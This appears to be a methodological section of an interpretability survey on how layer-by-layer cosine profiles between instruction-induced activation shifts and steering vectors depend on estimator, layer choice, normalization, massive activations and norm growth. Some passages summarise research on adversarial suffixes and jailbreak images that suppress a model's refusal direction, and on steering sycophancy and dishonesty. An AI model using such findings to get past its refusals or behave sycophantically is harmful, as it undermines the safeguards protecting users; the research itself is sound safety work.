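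Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways. Vectors from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed how four models answered personality questionnaires, but not how they played two games of risk. Vectors from the models' own choices in the games mostly changed how they played and not how they answered, and the two groups of vectors were nearly at right angles. A vector labeled "sycophancy" might likewise capture either how the model describes a flatterer or how it behaves when a user is wrong, and the activation shift from an instruction could align with one but not the other.

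Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors built from task instructions, such as an instruction to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, affected both the questionnaires and the games. But when they removed directions for surface cues such as large quantities, only 32% of the effect on the games remained. Shared cues can also raise the cosine between a prompt's activation shift and a vector built from similar instructions. If the vector was built from the same prompts, the two agree partly because they share data. Comparing the shift with a second vector, built without instructions, shows how much of the agreement depends on this overlap.

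The estimator, the formula that turns the examples into a direction, usually matters less. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, difference in means and logistic regression gave nearly the same direction in three of four cases. In the fourth, honesty in the Qwen model, the two directions had a cosine of 0.80, and the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. As overlap increases, the logistic regression direction turns further from the line between the group means in order to classify the examples correctly.

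Linear discriminant analysis, a related method, illustrates the reason. It starts from the difference in means and gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Suppose the difference in means is (1, 1), and the activations vary independently in the two dimensions, with variances of 1 and 9. Linear discriminant analysis divides each entry by the variance in that dimension and gets (1, 1/9). The cosine between the two directions is 0.78, although both come from the same data.

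For a layer profile, difference in means is the natural choice of vector, because the prompt-induced shift is also a difference between two averages. If the vector comes from a classifier, agreement can be well below 1 even when the prompt moves the average activation exactly from one group's average to the other's. This reduction in agreement may also vary by layer. In the Llama model from the honesty experiments, honest and dishonest activations still overlapped in early layers and were best separated around layer 32 of 80. A classifier's vector would therefore probably differ most from the difference in means in the early layers, which would make the early rise in agreement look steeper.

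The number of examples matters too, because noise in either vector lowers the cosine between them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500 pairs for most behaviors, and vectors from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, since the 500 pairs included the smaller sets. Suppose the true cosine between the prompt-induced shift and the steering vector is 0.8, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with its noise-free version. If the errors are independent, the measured cosine will be about 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65. A layer with noisier activations would therefore show a lower cosine even if the true cosine were the same as at other layers.

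Using the same inputs to compute both vectors can also raise the cosine, because the vectors then share sampling noise. *From Stories to Features* (2026) avoids this by splitting each concept's stories in half and comparing vectors only across halves. The split also provides a check on reliability, since the vectors from the two halves of one concept's stories should agree closely. For a layer profile, researchers can compute the shift from one set of questions and the steering vector from another, and repeat the split-half check at every layer.

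### A new vector at each layer, or one for all

The remaining choice, which layer the steering vector comes from, has the most predictable effect on the curve. Researchers can extract a new vector at each layer and compare it with the shift at that layer, or they can compare a single vector, usually from a middle layer where steering works well, with the shift at every layer.

A fixed vector makes sense for some questions. A developer who adds or monitors one vector wants to know how prompts move activations along exactly that vector. But the direction for a behavior changes from layer to layer, so a fixed vector gradually stops matching it. The measured cosine then depends both on the true agreement at layer l and on how far the behavior's direction has turned since layer m, where the vector came from:

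```
cos(d_l, v_m) = cos(d_l, v_l) × cos(v_l, v_m)
```

This holds if the part of the shift that doesn't lie along v_l is also at right angles to v_m. Real shifts won't satisfy this exactly, but the idealized case shows what happens when nothing else in the model favors the middle layers.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and the true agreement is 0.8 at every layer. Suppose also that the behavior's direction drifts independently at each step, with a cosine of 0.97 between adjacent layers, so that the cosine after k layers is 0.97^k. After ten layers the cosine is 0.74, so vectors taken ten layers apart have a measured agreement of 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.59.

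| Vector used | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 16 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vector at each layer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fixed vector from layer 16 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fixed vector from layer 26 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The rise, peak and fall in the table come entirely from the fixed layer 16 vector, since the true agreement never changes. A simple test for this effect is to repeat the measurement with a vector from another layer. If the peak moves to that layer, the fixed vector produced it.

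Directions drift in real models too. In Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found less drift in the second half of the model, so the curve for a fixed middle-layer vector should rise steeply and fall more gently. Drift can also be much faster than in the example. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed difference-in-means directions through the layers in which a concept forms, and found that a concept's directions at the start and end of that range had an average cosine of only 0.285. Measured with the vector from the start, a true agreement of 0.8 at the end would appear as 0.23.

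The size of the artefact depends on the behavior and the model. Izawa and colleagues' persona vectors turned sharply once and then stayed nearly constant in later layers, so a fixed vector from any of those later layers would give a plateau across them instead of a peak.

Comparing vectors from different layers causes the same problem outside layer profiles. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared steering vectors, each taken from its own selected layer. Several had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of them. In all of the paper's cross-layer comparisons, the unaligned vectors came from layers 1 to 7. These vectors may well represent something different, but they would probably look unaligned even if they represented the same thing. Kocielnik and colleagues avoid the problem by computing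 each cosine within a layer and then averaging over layers.

Similarity can still peak in a same-layer comparison. Panickssery and colleagues compared vectors from the chat and base versions of Llama 2 and found that similarity declined with depth except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. Layer mismatch cannot explain that peak, but the comparison did not test the effect of prompts.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a fixed vector for a well-known cosine plot in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 chat models, they computed a refusal direction at every layer and at several template tokens, and kept the most effective one. They then compared this vector with the last-token activations across the layers of the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The cosine was high for harmful instructions and stayed high when they appended random text. It dropped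 to about the level of harmless instructions when they appended an adversarial suffix, a string optimized to get past the model's refusals.

The plot supports Arditi and colleagues' conclusion that the suffix suppresses the refusal direction, because that conclusion depends on comparing different prompts at the same layer. A fixed direction also suits their main experiment, in which they removed one direction from every layer. But the curves across layers are not agreement profiles, because Arditi and colleagues used the same vector at every layer and compared it with the activations themselves rather than with the shift that the suffix caused.

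Using raw activations instead of shifts can change the shape of the layer-by-layer cosine curve even when the shift and the steering vector stay the same. Suppose the activation without an instruction is (10, 0), the instruction adds (0, 2), and the steering vector points along (0, 1). The shift has a cosine of 1 with the vector, but the instructed activation, (10, 2), has a cosine of only 0.20. If the activation without the instruction is (4, 0) at another layer, the same shift produces an instructed activation of (4, 2), whose cosine is 0.45.

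The effect is also large in real models. In the experiment with half-finished answers, the shift had a cosine of only 0.24 with the full activation in Gemma, 0.23 in Qwen and 0.52 in Llama. A steering vector that matched the shift perfectly would therefore have had the same cosines with the full activation.

### What to record

To let someone else reproduce a layer profile, researchers should record:

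- the exact model version and the full chat template
- the wording of the instruction, its place in the prompt, and the baseline (no instruction, a neutral one or the opposite one)
- the tokens they read for the shift and for the steering vector
- the response text, which run produced it, and any responses they dropped
- the examples behind the vector, how many there were, and whether the shift used the same ones
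- the estimator and its settings
- the layer each vector came from, and whether layer numbers refer to the stream before or after a layer (Arditi and colleagues count from before)
- whether the shift is accumulated or local
- the cosine at every layer as a number, since a figure alone makes small declines hard to check

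## Choosing a measure and a normalization

The same prompt-induced shifts and steering vectors can give differently shaped curves, depending on whether researchers plot an angle or a length and whether they normalize the activations first. Some of these choices only rescale the values at a layer, while others change the angle between the two vectors and may do so more at some layers than at others.

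### Angle and length

In the earlier two-dimensional example, doubling every activation doubled the projection but left the cosine unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor k, because the shift d and the steering vector v both become k times as long:

```
cosine:      (k d) · (k v) / (|k d| |k v|)  =  k² (d · v) / (k² |d| |v|)  =  cos(d, v)
projection:  (k d) · (k v) / |k v|          =  k² (d · v) / (k |v|)       =  k × (d · v) / |v|
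```

A projection curve that rises across layers may therefore show only that activations are larger in later layers.

Projection equals the length of the shift times the cosine, so the two curves can have quite different shapes. In this made-up model, the shift is always a tenth as long as a typical activation:

| Layer | Typical norm | Length of shift | Cosine | Projection | Projection / typical norm |
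|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 20 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 40 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 80 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.04 |

The cosine peaks at layer 16, while the projection keeps rising until layer 32, the last layer. The prompt matches the steering vector worst at layer 32, but someone who saw only the projection would conclude that it matches best there.

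The cosine has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't depend on how large the shift is. If an instruction barely changes the activations at layer 3, the cosine there can still be 0.8. Plotting the length of the shift next to the cosine makes such layers easy to spot.

Dividing the projection by the layer's typical norm, as in the last column, removes the layer's overall scale but keeps information about size. *From Stories to Features* uses the same idea for steering. It scales each concept vector to length one, then multiplies it by the mean norm of the layer's activations and by a strength of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. A strength of 0.25 therefore adds a vector whose length is a quarter of the mean activation norm, whatever the layer or model.

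A mean norm can be misleading, however, because a few tokens have much larger activations than the rest. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models. In Llama-3-8B the average norm was about 12, but the largest was 549. If a 20-token prompt has one token with a norm of 549 and nineteen with a norm of 12, its mean norm is 39, more than three times the typical value. *From Stories to Features* averages over the tokens of the model's answers, which leaves out the start of the prompt, where such tokens often occur. The median would also avoid the problem.

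### Dividing each activation by its own length

Researchers can also divide each activation by its own length before subtracting. This changes angles, because the activations with and without the instruction usually have different lengths. The proof above doesn't apply here, since it required one number k for the whole layer.

Let h be the activation without the instruction, h + d the activation with it, and ĥ = h / |h| the direction of h. If d is small compared with h, only the part of d that lies along h changes the length noticeably, so |h + d| is about |h| + ĥ · d. Then:

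```
(h + d) / |h + d|  ≈  (h + d) / |h| × (1 - (ĥ · d) / |h|)
                   ≈  h / |h|  +  (d - ĥ(ĥ · d)) / |h|
```

Subtracting the normalized starting activation, h / |h|, leaves the normalized shift:

```
(d - ĥ(ĥ · d)) / |h|
```

Normalizing removes ĥ(ĥ · d), the part of the shift that lies along the current activation. If an instruction only made the activation longer, the normalized shift would be zero.

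Take an activation h = (100, 0, 0) and a prompt-induced shift d = (6, 1, 0). Suppose the activation for an example with the behavior differs from h by v = (6, 0, 1). The raw cosine between d and v is 36 / 37, or 0.97. After each activation is scaled to unit length, the two shifts are roughly (0, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0, 0.01), and their cosine is about zero. Both results are correct, because the instruction and the behavior both lengthen the activation but otherwise change it in orthogonal directions.

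Normalizing first also changes how much each input counts in the average. The formula divides every shift by |h|, so an input whose activation is half as long as another's gets twice the weight.

Whether to normalize depends on the question. Each sublayer takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream as input, so normalized shifts are closer to what the next sublayer receives. But raw shifts are better for testing whether a prompt makes the same change to the stream as steering does, because developers add steering vectors before the rescaling, and the rescaling can cancel part of them.

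### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The model's own normalization does more than divide by length. As Gupta and colleagues explain, LayerNorm first removes the part of the activation that lies along the uniform vector, (1, 1, ..., 1), which is the same as subtracting the mean of the coordinates from each one. It then rescales what is left to length √n, where n is the number of coordinates. Finally, it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, the gain, and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm skips the first step and usually has no bias:

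```
LayerNorm(h) = gain × √n × m / |m| + bias,   where m = h - (mean of h's coordinates)
RMSNorm(h)   = gain × √n × h / |h|
```

The bias cancels when researchers subtract one normalized activation from another, but the other steps can all change the cosine between shifts.

Subtracting the mean probably matters little in practice, although it can have a large effect in principle. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, but subtracting their means gives (1, -1) and (-1, 1), which point in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues found that activations in six of their seven models were almost at right angles to the uniform vector, with average angles between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 101.5 degrees, a cosine of -0.2. They measured whole activations, though, and the shift from a particular instruction could have a larger component along the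 uniform vector. Researchers can check this by taking the mean of the shift's coordinates.

The gain matters more, since it stretches some coordinates and shrinks others. In Llama-3-8B, normalization rotated activations by an average of 20 degrees before attention and 25 degrees before the MLP. Dividing an activation by its length can't rotate it, so in a model with RMSNorm the whole rotation comes from the gain. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, the rotations were 49 and 53 degrees. At 53 degrees, the cosine between an activation and its normalized version is only 0.6.

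A layer's two normalizations have different gains, so a cosine computed after normalization depends on which one the researchers used. For the stream after layer l, the natural choice is the normalization before attention in layer l + 1, since attention is the next sublayer to read the stream.

Gains also generally increase in later layers and often reach about 100 in models with standard attention, according to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026). This can affect the cosine only if the gain differs between coordinates. By the same proof as before, doubling every coordinate's gain would leave the cosine unchanged, although it would double projections measured after normalization.

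### A few very large coordinates

In the example with d = (6, 1, 0) and v = (6, 0, 1), the first coordinate accounts for the entire dot product. Without it, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. A gain of (0.05, 1, 1) has nearly the same effect, turning the vectors into (0.3, 1, 0) and (0.3, 0, 1). The cosine can therefore fall from 0.97 in the raw stream to 0.09 / 1.09, or about 0.08, in the next sublayer's input.

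Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found coordinates like this in models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 families. These coordinates, which they call residual sinks, are much larger than the rest at almost every token, whatever the input. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model they trained, the sink was coordinate 304. The gain was close to 1 for most coordinates but as low as 0.004 for coordinate 304, so the model shrinks this coordinate even more than in the example before it reaches a sublayer.

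A large coordinate affects the shift only if the instruction changes it. If its value is 1,000 with and without the instruction, subtraction removes it. But a 1% change adds 10 to the shift, which could easily outweigh all the other coordinates combined.

Some large values, called massive activations, occur only at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation, depending on the model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four extremely large values among the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer of Llama-2-7B for a short text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) cites a definition under which a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they appear after several early layers and shrink near the last one. *Understanding the Importance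 of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also found that they emerge early in small GPT and Pythia models, and that the residual stream then carries them through the later layers.

These tokens are bad places to measure a prompt's effect because the rest of the prompt barely changes their activation vectors. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once a massive activation has appeared at a token, the activation vector there has nearly the same direction for different inputs and in all later layers.

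Tokens with very large norms can also distort averages over a whole prompt. Suppose the first token has a norm of 549, and the prompt is 20 tokens long without the instruction and 40 tokens long with it. The first token's activation can be identical in both runs because no other token precedes it. Yet it contributes 549 / 20 = 27.5 to the norm of one average and 549 / 40 = 13.7 to the other. The difference of 13.7 is larger than the norm of a typical Llama-3-8B activation, and it comes only from the change in prompt length.

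If the examples used to compute the steering vector also differ in length, the vector contains the same false component. The cosine between the shift and the vector is then close to 1 if the instruction and the behavior both come with longer text, and close to -1 if only one of them does and the other comes with shorter text. Massive activations are absent in the earliest layers and shrink near the output, so in the first case the cosine would rise early, stay high in the middle layers and fall at the end. Prompt length alone could therefore produce the agreement profile that is usually described. Excluding the first token and the delimiters, or reading activations only at response tokens, prevents this.

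To check whether a few coordinates dominate a cosine, researchers can calculate each coordinate's share of the dot product:

```
share of coordinate i = d_i × v_i / (d · v)
```

Researchers can recompute the whole layer profile without the coordinates that contribute most to the cosine, dropping the same ones at every layer. If removing five coordinates out of 4,096 lowers the cosine from 0.9 to 0.3, those five accounted for most of the agreement. Researchers can also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over ordinary text, which avoids deciding how many coordinates to drop.

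The large coordinates do matter, however. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models with a cap on activation values. With a cap of 100, training broke down in a model with standard attention, and even a cap of 1,000 made the final model slightly worse. They argue that the large values serve to control scale. Normalization divides by the length of the whole activation, so when one coordinate grows, all the others shrink in the normalized copy. An instruction that changes a residual sink could therefore shrink or enlarge every other coordinate that the next sublayer receives, and a cosine computed without the sink coordinate would not reflect this.

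The largest components of a shift are also not always the most important. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models and found that the direction in the stream that most directly raises the score of the predicted next token is nearly at right angles to the directions in which activations vary most between prompts. Since large components dominate a cosine, two shifts can have a high cosine similarity and still favor different next tokens.

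### Subtracting the shift that any added text causes

Adding any instruction makes the prompt longer and gives the model something to follow. The shifts from "be sycophantic" and "answer in French" may therefore have a part in common. Call this common part c and the rest of a given shift s, so that the full shift is d = c + s.

The common part can lower agreement. A persona vector is the difference between activations under positive and negative instructions, so c cancels out of the vector but stays in the shift. If c is at right angles to both s and v, then:

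```
cos(d, v) = cos(s, v) × |s| / |d|
```

Suppose the specific part s has a cosine of 0.8 with the steering vector at every layer. At an early layer where the common part c is three times as long as s, the measured cosine is 0.25. At a later layer where they are equally long, it is 0.57. The measured cosine rises only because c makes up less of the shift.

The common part can also raise agreement if the steering vector comes from comparing instructed prompts with uninstructed ones, because both vectors then contain it. If d = (5, 2, 0), v = (5, 0, 2) and the common part is (5, 0, 0), the cosine is 25 / 29, or 0.86. Subtracting the common part from both vectors reduces the cosine to 0.

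The clearest measurement of a common shift comes from vision-language models. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts with no image, with an ordinary image and with an image designed to jailbreak the model. They averaged the shift that each kind of image caused. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two average shifts had a cosine of 0.949. Across five models, at three layers each, the cosine was at least 0.75. Yin and colleagues conclude that most of the shift represents only the presence of an image.

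The similarity between the two shifts varied by layer, and the pattern differed between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the cosine fell from 0.99 at layer 8 to 0.90 at layer 24, while in Pixtral-12B it rose from 0.75 at layer 10 to 0.87 at layer 30. These results don't justify assuming that a common shift affects all layers equally or that it always matters most in early layers.

Yin and colleagues also compared the activation shift caused by ordinary images with a refusal direction built from text alone. The cosine was positive at all 15 combinations of model and layer and averaged 0.35, 15 to 25 times what they would expect from random vectors. They take this as evidence that the two directions partly overlap. But if harmless images give an average cosine of 0.35 with a refusal direction, an instruction with the same cosine may not be affecting refusal specifically. The average cosine for unrelated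 instructions is therefore a better baseline than random vectors.

The common part, c, may be smaller for text instructions than for images, so researchers should measure it in the model they are studying. They can estimate it by averaging the shifts from many instructions that have nothing to do with the behavior but match the tested instruction in length, format and place in the prompt. If half of them asked for a friendly tone, subtracting their average would probably remove part of the sycophancy shift. When c has to be subtracted from both the shift and the steering vector, researchers should use a separate set of unrelated instructions for each, so that the two don't share sampling noise.

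The common part c can affect behavior, so subtracting it removes more than noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 16% of jailbreak prompts when they came with their images. When Yin and colleagues subtracted the common image direction at layer 16, the model refused 62%. Subtracting a random direction of the same length left the rate at 16%. It is therefore best to report the cosine both before and after the subtraction. The cosine before compares the instruction's whole effect with the steering vector, and the cosine after compares only what sets this instruction apart from others.

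Yin and colleagues found that jailbreak images also caused larger shifts than ordinary images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in almost the same direction. Cosine similarity would not capture most of this difference. The result is compatible with Guda's finding that activations vary mainly in direction and that direction, not length, drives behavior, because Guda is describing the activations themselves, not the shifts. A longer shift turns the activation further from its original direction, even if the activation's own length hardly changes.

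Researchers can also use unrelated instructions to standardize the projection, much as *From Stories to Features* standardizes its scores when comparing many concepts. They subtract the mean of the unrelated instructions' projections and divide by the standard deviation of those projections. If "be sycophantic" has a projection of 6 and unrelated instructions average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardized projection is 4, which is far outside the usual range. Multiplying all activations by k leaves this value unchanged because k cancels. The standardized projection can be high even when the cosine is low if unrelated instructions all have nearly the same projection.

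Subtracting the average activation is a different operation. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this at every layer before comparing activations from neighboring layers, and described it as a control for growing norms. A cosine needs no such control, because it already ignores scale. What the subtraction does remove is the component that all activations at a layer share, which matters when comparing the activations themselves. It makes no difference to a prompt-induced shift, because the average cancels:

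```
(h_with - average) - (h_without - average) = h_with - h_without
```

### The last hidden state

Many researchers record activations with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list of "hidden states" with one entry for the embeddings and one for each layer. The last entry is often not the last layer's raw output. The library's *Model outputs* documentation page warns that some models normalize or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it.

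In a change merged in October 2025, the developer zucchini-nlp (2025) explains that the library's shared code replaces the last entry with the model's final hidden state, and that this is correct only for language models. A language model's final state has already passed through the normalization before the output, but most vision models return the state from before their last normalization. The change therefore added an option to turn off the replacement.

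For a 32-layer language model, the list therefore has 33 entries. The first 32 come from the raw stream, and the last is taken after the final normalization, which divides each activation by its own length and multiplies each coordinate by a gain. The last point of a layer profile is then in a different space from the others. Suppose the raw cosine is 0.97 at every layer, as in the example, and the final gain is (0.05, 1, 1). The profile would be flat at 0.97 and then drop to about 0.08 or lower at the last point. This drop would come from how the software records the last entry, even though it would look as if the prompt and the steering vector diverged at the output.

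Researchers can check whether the last entry of the list is normalized by comparing it with the library's separate `last_hidden_state` output. If the two are identical in a language model, the entry is almost certainly normalized. To get the raw value, researchers can attach a hook, a small function that copies a layer's output during a run, to the last layer. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes how the library uses hooks to collect each layer's output. Lawson and colleagues recorded last-layer activations before the final normalization, which keeps them comparable with activations from the other layers.

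Other software makes the choice explicit. Modular, which makes software for running models, documents one option for returning every token's hidden states and another for returning them after the final normalization. Because this behavior differs between libraries and can change between versions, a published profile should name the library, its version and the source of the last point.

### Which measure to use

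For most layer profiles, the raw cosine is the best main curve because it doesn't depend on the layer's overall scale and is measured in the stream where developers add steering vectors. It should be shown with the length of the shift and a second cosine curve computed after subtracting the common part. The other measures are mostly useful for checking why a curve has its shape.

| Measure | What it ignores | When to use it |
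|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | The size of the shift and the layer's overall scale | To compare directions across layers |
| Length of the shift | Direction | To find layers where the instruction has little effect |
| Projection | Any part of the shift at right angles to the steering vector | To monitor prompts at one fixed layer |
| Projection divided by the layer's typical norm | The layer's overall scale, and any part of the shift at right angles to the vector | To compare how far a prompt moves activations along the vector at different layers |
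| Standardized projection | The layer's overall scale, and the average effect of unrelated instructions | To test whether an instruction stands out from others |
| Cosine after dividing each activation by its own length | Changes along the current activation | To test whether agreement comes mainly from longer or shorter activations |
| Cosine after the model's own normalization | Changes along the current activation, and most of the change in coordinates with a small gain | To compare what the next sublayer reads |
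| Cosine without the largest coordinates | Those coordinates, including their effect on scale | To test whether a few coordinates produce the agreement |
| Cosine after subtracting the average shift from unrelated instructions | Whatever most added instructions have in common | To isolate the effect of one instruction |

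## How much of the curve growing activation norms can produce

In most models, activations get larger in later layers, where agreement between the prompt-induced shift and the steering vector is usually said to fall. Cosine similarity ignores a layer's overall scale, so size alone can't cause the fall. But activations grow because layers add to the residual stream, and those additions can make the shift and the steering vector point in less similar directions.

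### How fast activations grow

In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm of a typical token's activation grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the model. Over twenty layers this compounds to a factor of 2.4. Lawson and colleagues also found that the mean norm rises across layers, using 10 million tokens. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes the growth in pre-norm models as nearly exponential, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats it as well known.

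The norm's growth rate varies a lot between models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (Shin, 2026) found that the median norm at the last token of 36 prompts grew from 40.8 at layer 7 to 547.3 at layer 28, a factor of 13. Layer 28 is the model's last, so the two values are comparable only if both come from the raw residual stream.

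Activation norms can also grow mostly near the output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studied a 2-billion-parameter model in which the norm jumped from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, 92% of the way through the model. Any effect of such a jump on agreement would appear in the last few layers, which several of the published comparisons left out.

### Why they grow

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the growth with a toy model in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. In a high-dimensional space such vectors are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up, and the stream's norm is about √L after L layers, or 6.9 after 48. But square-root growth slows with depth. The norm would rise by a factor of 1.4 between layers 24 and 48, while growth of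 4.5% per layer gives a factor of 2.9.

Later layers must therefore also add longer vectors, or vectors that point the same way as the stream. Franke and colleagues argue that they add longer ones, because a short vector would hardly affect a stream that is already large. Training usually penalizes large weights, so they think the gains in the normalization steps produce most of the increase. Longer vectors can't be the whole explanation, because Csordás and colleagues found that sublayer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B grow more slowly than the stream. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports much the same for models trained for the paper, where the variance of the stream grew substantially and that of the attention and MLP outputs only moderately.

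Evidence also suggests that layers add vectors pointing in the same direction as the stream. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) multiplied each layer's output by the current size of the stream, and training became highly unstable. They explain that a layer's output often resembles its input, especially early in training, so each layer enlarged the stream and the growth compounded.

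For the agreement profile, the direction of the additions matters more than the growth itself. To make the norm grow by 4.5% in one layer, an addition at right angles to the stream must be 30% as long as the stream, since √(1 + 0.303²) = 1.045. One that points along the stream needs to be only 4.5% as long. The two look the same in a plot of norms, but only the right-angled addition turns the stream, by 17 degrees.

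Csordás and colleagues measured the direction of each layer's addition to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten math problems. After a few early layers, the rest of the first half of the model mostly added vectors that pointed against the stream, while the second half mostly reinforced it. Each layer's output also shrank relative to the stream around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. So in the second half of this model, where agreement is supposed to fall, most layers change the stream's direction relatively little. But these measurements are of whole activations, and a layer can reinforce the stream as a whole without reinforcing the small part of it that comes from an instruction.

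### How much of the growth reaches the shift

The norm of the residual stream can grow without changing the prompt-induced shift. Suppose an activation is (10, 0, 0) without the instruction and (10, 1, 0) with it, so the shift is (0, 1, 0). A later layer then adds (0, 0, 20) in both runs. The norm without the instruction rises from 10 to 22.4, but the shift is still (0, 1, 0), because subtraction removes whatever the layer adds in both runs.

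What matters is how the shift itself changes. It follows from Heyman and Vandeputte's definitions of the accumulated and local shift that each layer changes the accumulated shift in two ways:

```
d_l = d_(l-1) + p_l + c_l
```

Here p_l is the local shift, which comes directly from the instruction's tokens, and c_l is layer l's response to changes made in earlier layers. For the instruction "be sycophantic", p_l might add the request to flatter, and c_l might add the plans and wording that follow from it.

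Both shifts grow with depth in absolute length, but Heyman and Vandeputte also plot their lengths divided by the norm of the instructed activations. They give no values in the text, but describe a dip in the local shift in the early-to-middle layers of the Llama models and a downward, oscillating trend in Qwen2.5-7B. Since the absolute length increases, the downward trend must be in the relative length. The accumulated shift probably also levels off only in relative length near the layer chosen for steering. If so, its absolute length keeps growing after that layer, at about the same rate as the activation norm.

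The growth after that point must come mostly from c_l. The last large local shift is usually at or just before the steering layer, so later layers take little more directly from the instruction and mainly process changes that earlier layers made. Whether agreement falls depends on whether this processing strengthens the existing shift or adds something new to it.

Heyman and Vandeputte plot the average length of the shifts at individual tokens, whereas agreement uses the length of the average shift. If the later additions point in different directions at different tokens, they lengthen the individual shifts but partly cancel in the average, so the plotted lengths can overstate how much the average shift grows.

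Steering vectors also seem to get longer as activation norms grow. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for emotions in a vision-language model. Between layers 22 and 24, mean activation norms ranged from about 244 to 391, and vector norms from 33 to 59. At both ends of these ranges, the vectors are about a seventh as long as the activations.

### What growth can do to the cosine

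Suppose the shift d and the steering vector v both have length 1 at some middle layer, and their cosine is 0.8. Later layers add a to the shift and b to the vector until both have length G. If a and b are at right angles to each other and to everything that was there before, the dot product doesn't change, but the lengths do:

```
cosine = (d + a) · (v + b) / (|d + a| |v + b|) = (d · v) / (G × G) = 0.8 / G²
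```

If activation norms grow 4.5% per layer, G is 1.55 after ten layers and agreement is 0.33. After twenty layers, G is 2.41 and agreement is 0.14. If the later layers instead only amplify the two vectors, d and v become G × d and G × v, and agreement stays at 0.8 however large G gets.

Most real cases are probably somewhere between these extremes, because the additions to the two vectors can partly agree. If r is the cosine between a and b, then:

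```
cosine = 0.8 × (1 / G²) + r × (1 - 1 / G²)
```

Agreement at a later layer is therefore a weighted average of the old agreement and the agreement of the new content, r, with weights set by growth. After twenty layers of 4.5% growth, the old content has a weight of 0.17. If r is 0.5, agreement falls to 0.55, and if r is 0.9, it rises to 0.88. Growth gives new content more weight but doesn't determine whether that content raises or lowers agreement. Agreement peaks in the middle layers only if the layers before the peak add content that agrees well and later layers add content that agrees less well.

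The measured growth factors show how large the effect would be in the worst case, where shift and vector grow as fast as the activations and all the new content is unrelated:

| Model | Layers | Growth factor | Agreement, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 10 layers at 4.5% | 1.55 | 0.33 |
| GPT2-XL | 20 layers at 4.5% | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | The range analyzed | 1.5 | 0.36 |
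| GPT-2 small | The range analyzed | 4.3 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | The range analyzed | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 to 28 | 13.4 | 0.004 |
| The 2-billion-parameter model in *Look Before You Steer* | 22 to 24 | 2.5 | 0.13 |

Unrelated additions could easily produce the whole late fall, and in the last model they could do so within two layers. But this worst case is unrealistic for at least some behaviors. If a steering vector doubled in length through additions at right angles to it, its cosine with its earlier version would be 0.5. The persona vectors that Izawa and colleagues extracted from Qwen2.5-7B instead kept nearly the same direction from layer 20 to the end, so the net effect of the later layers must have been mostly to preserve or amplify them.

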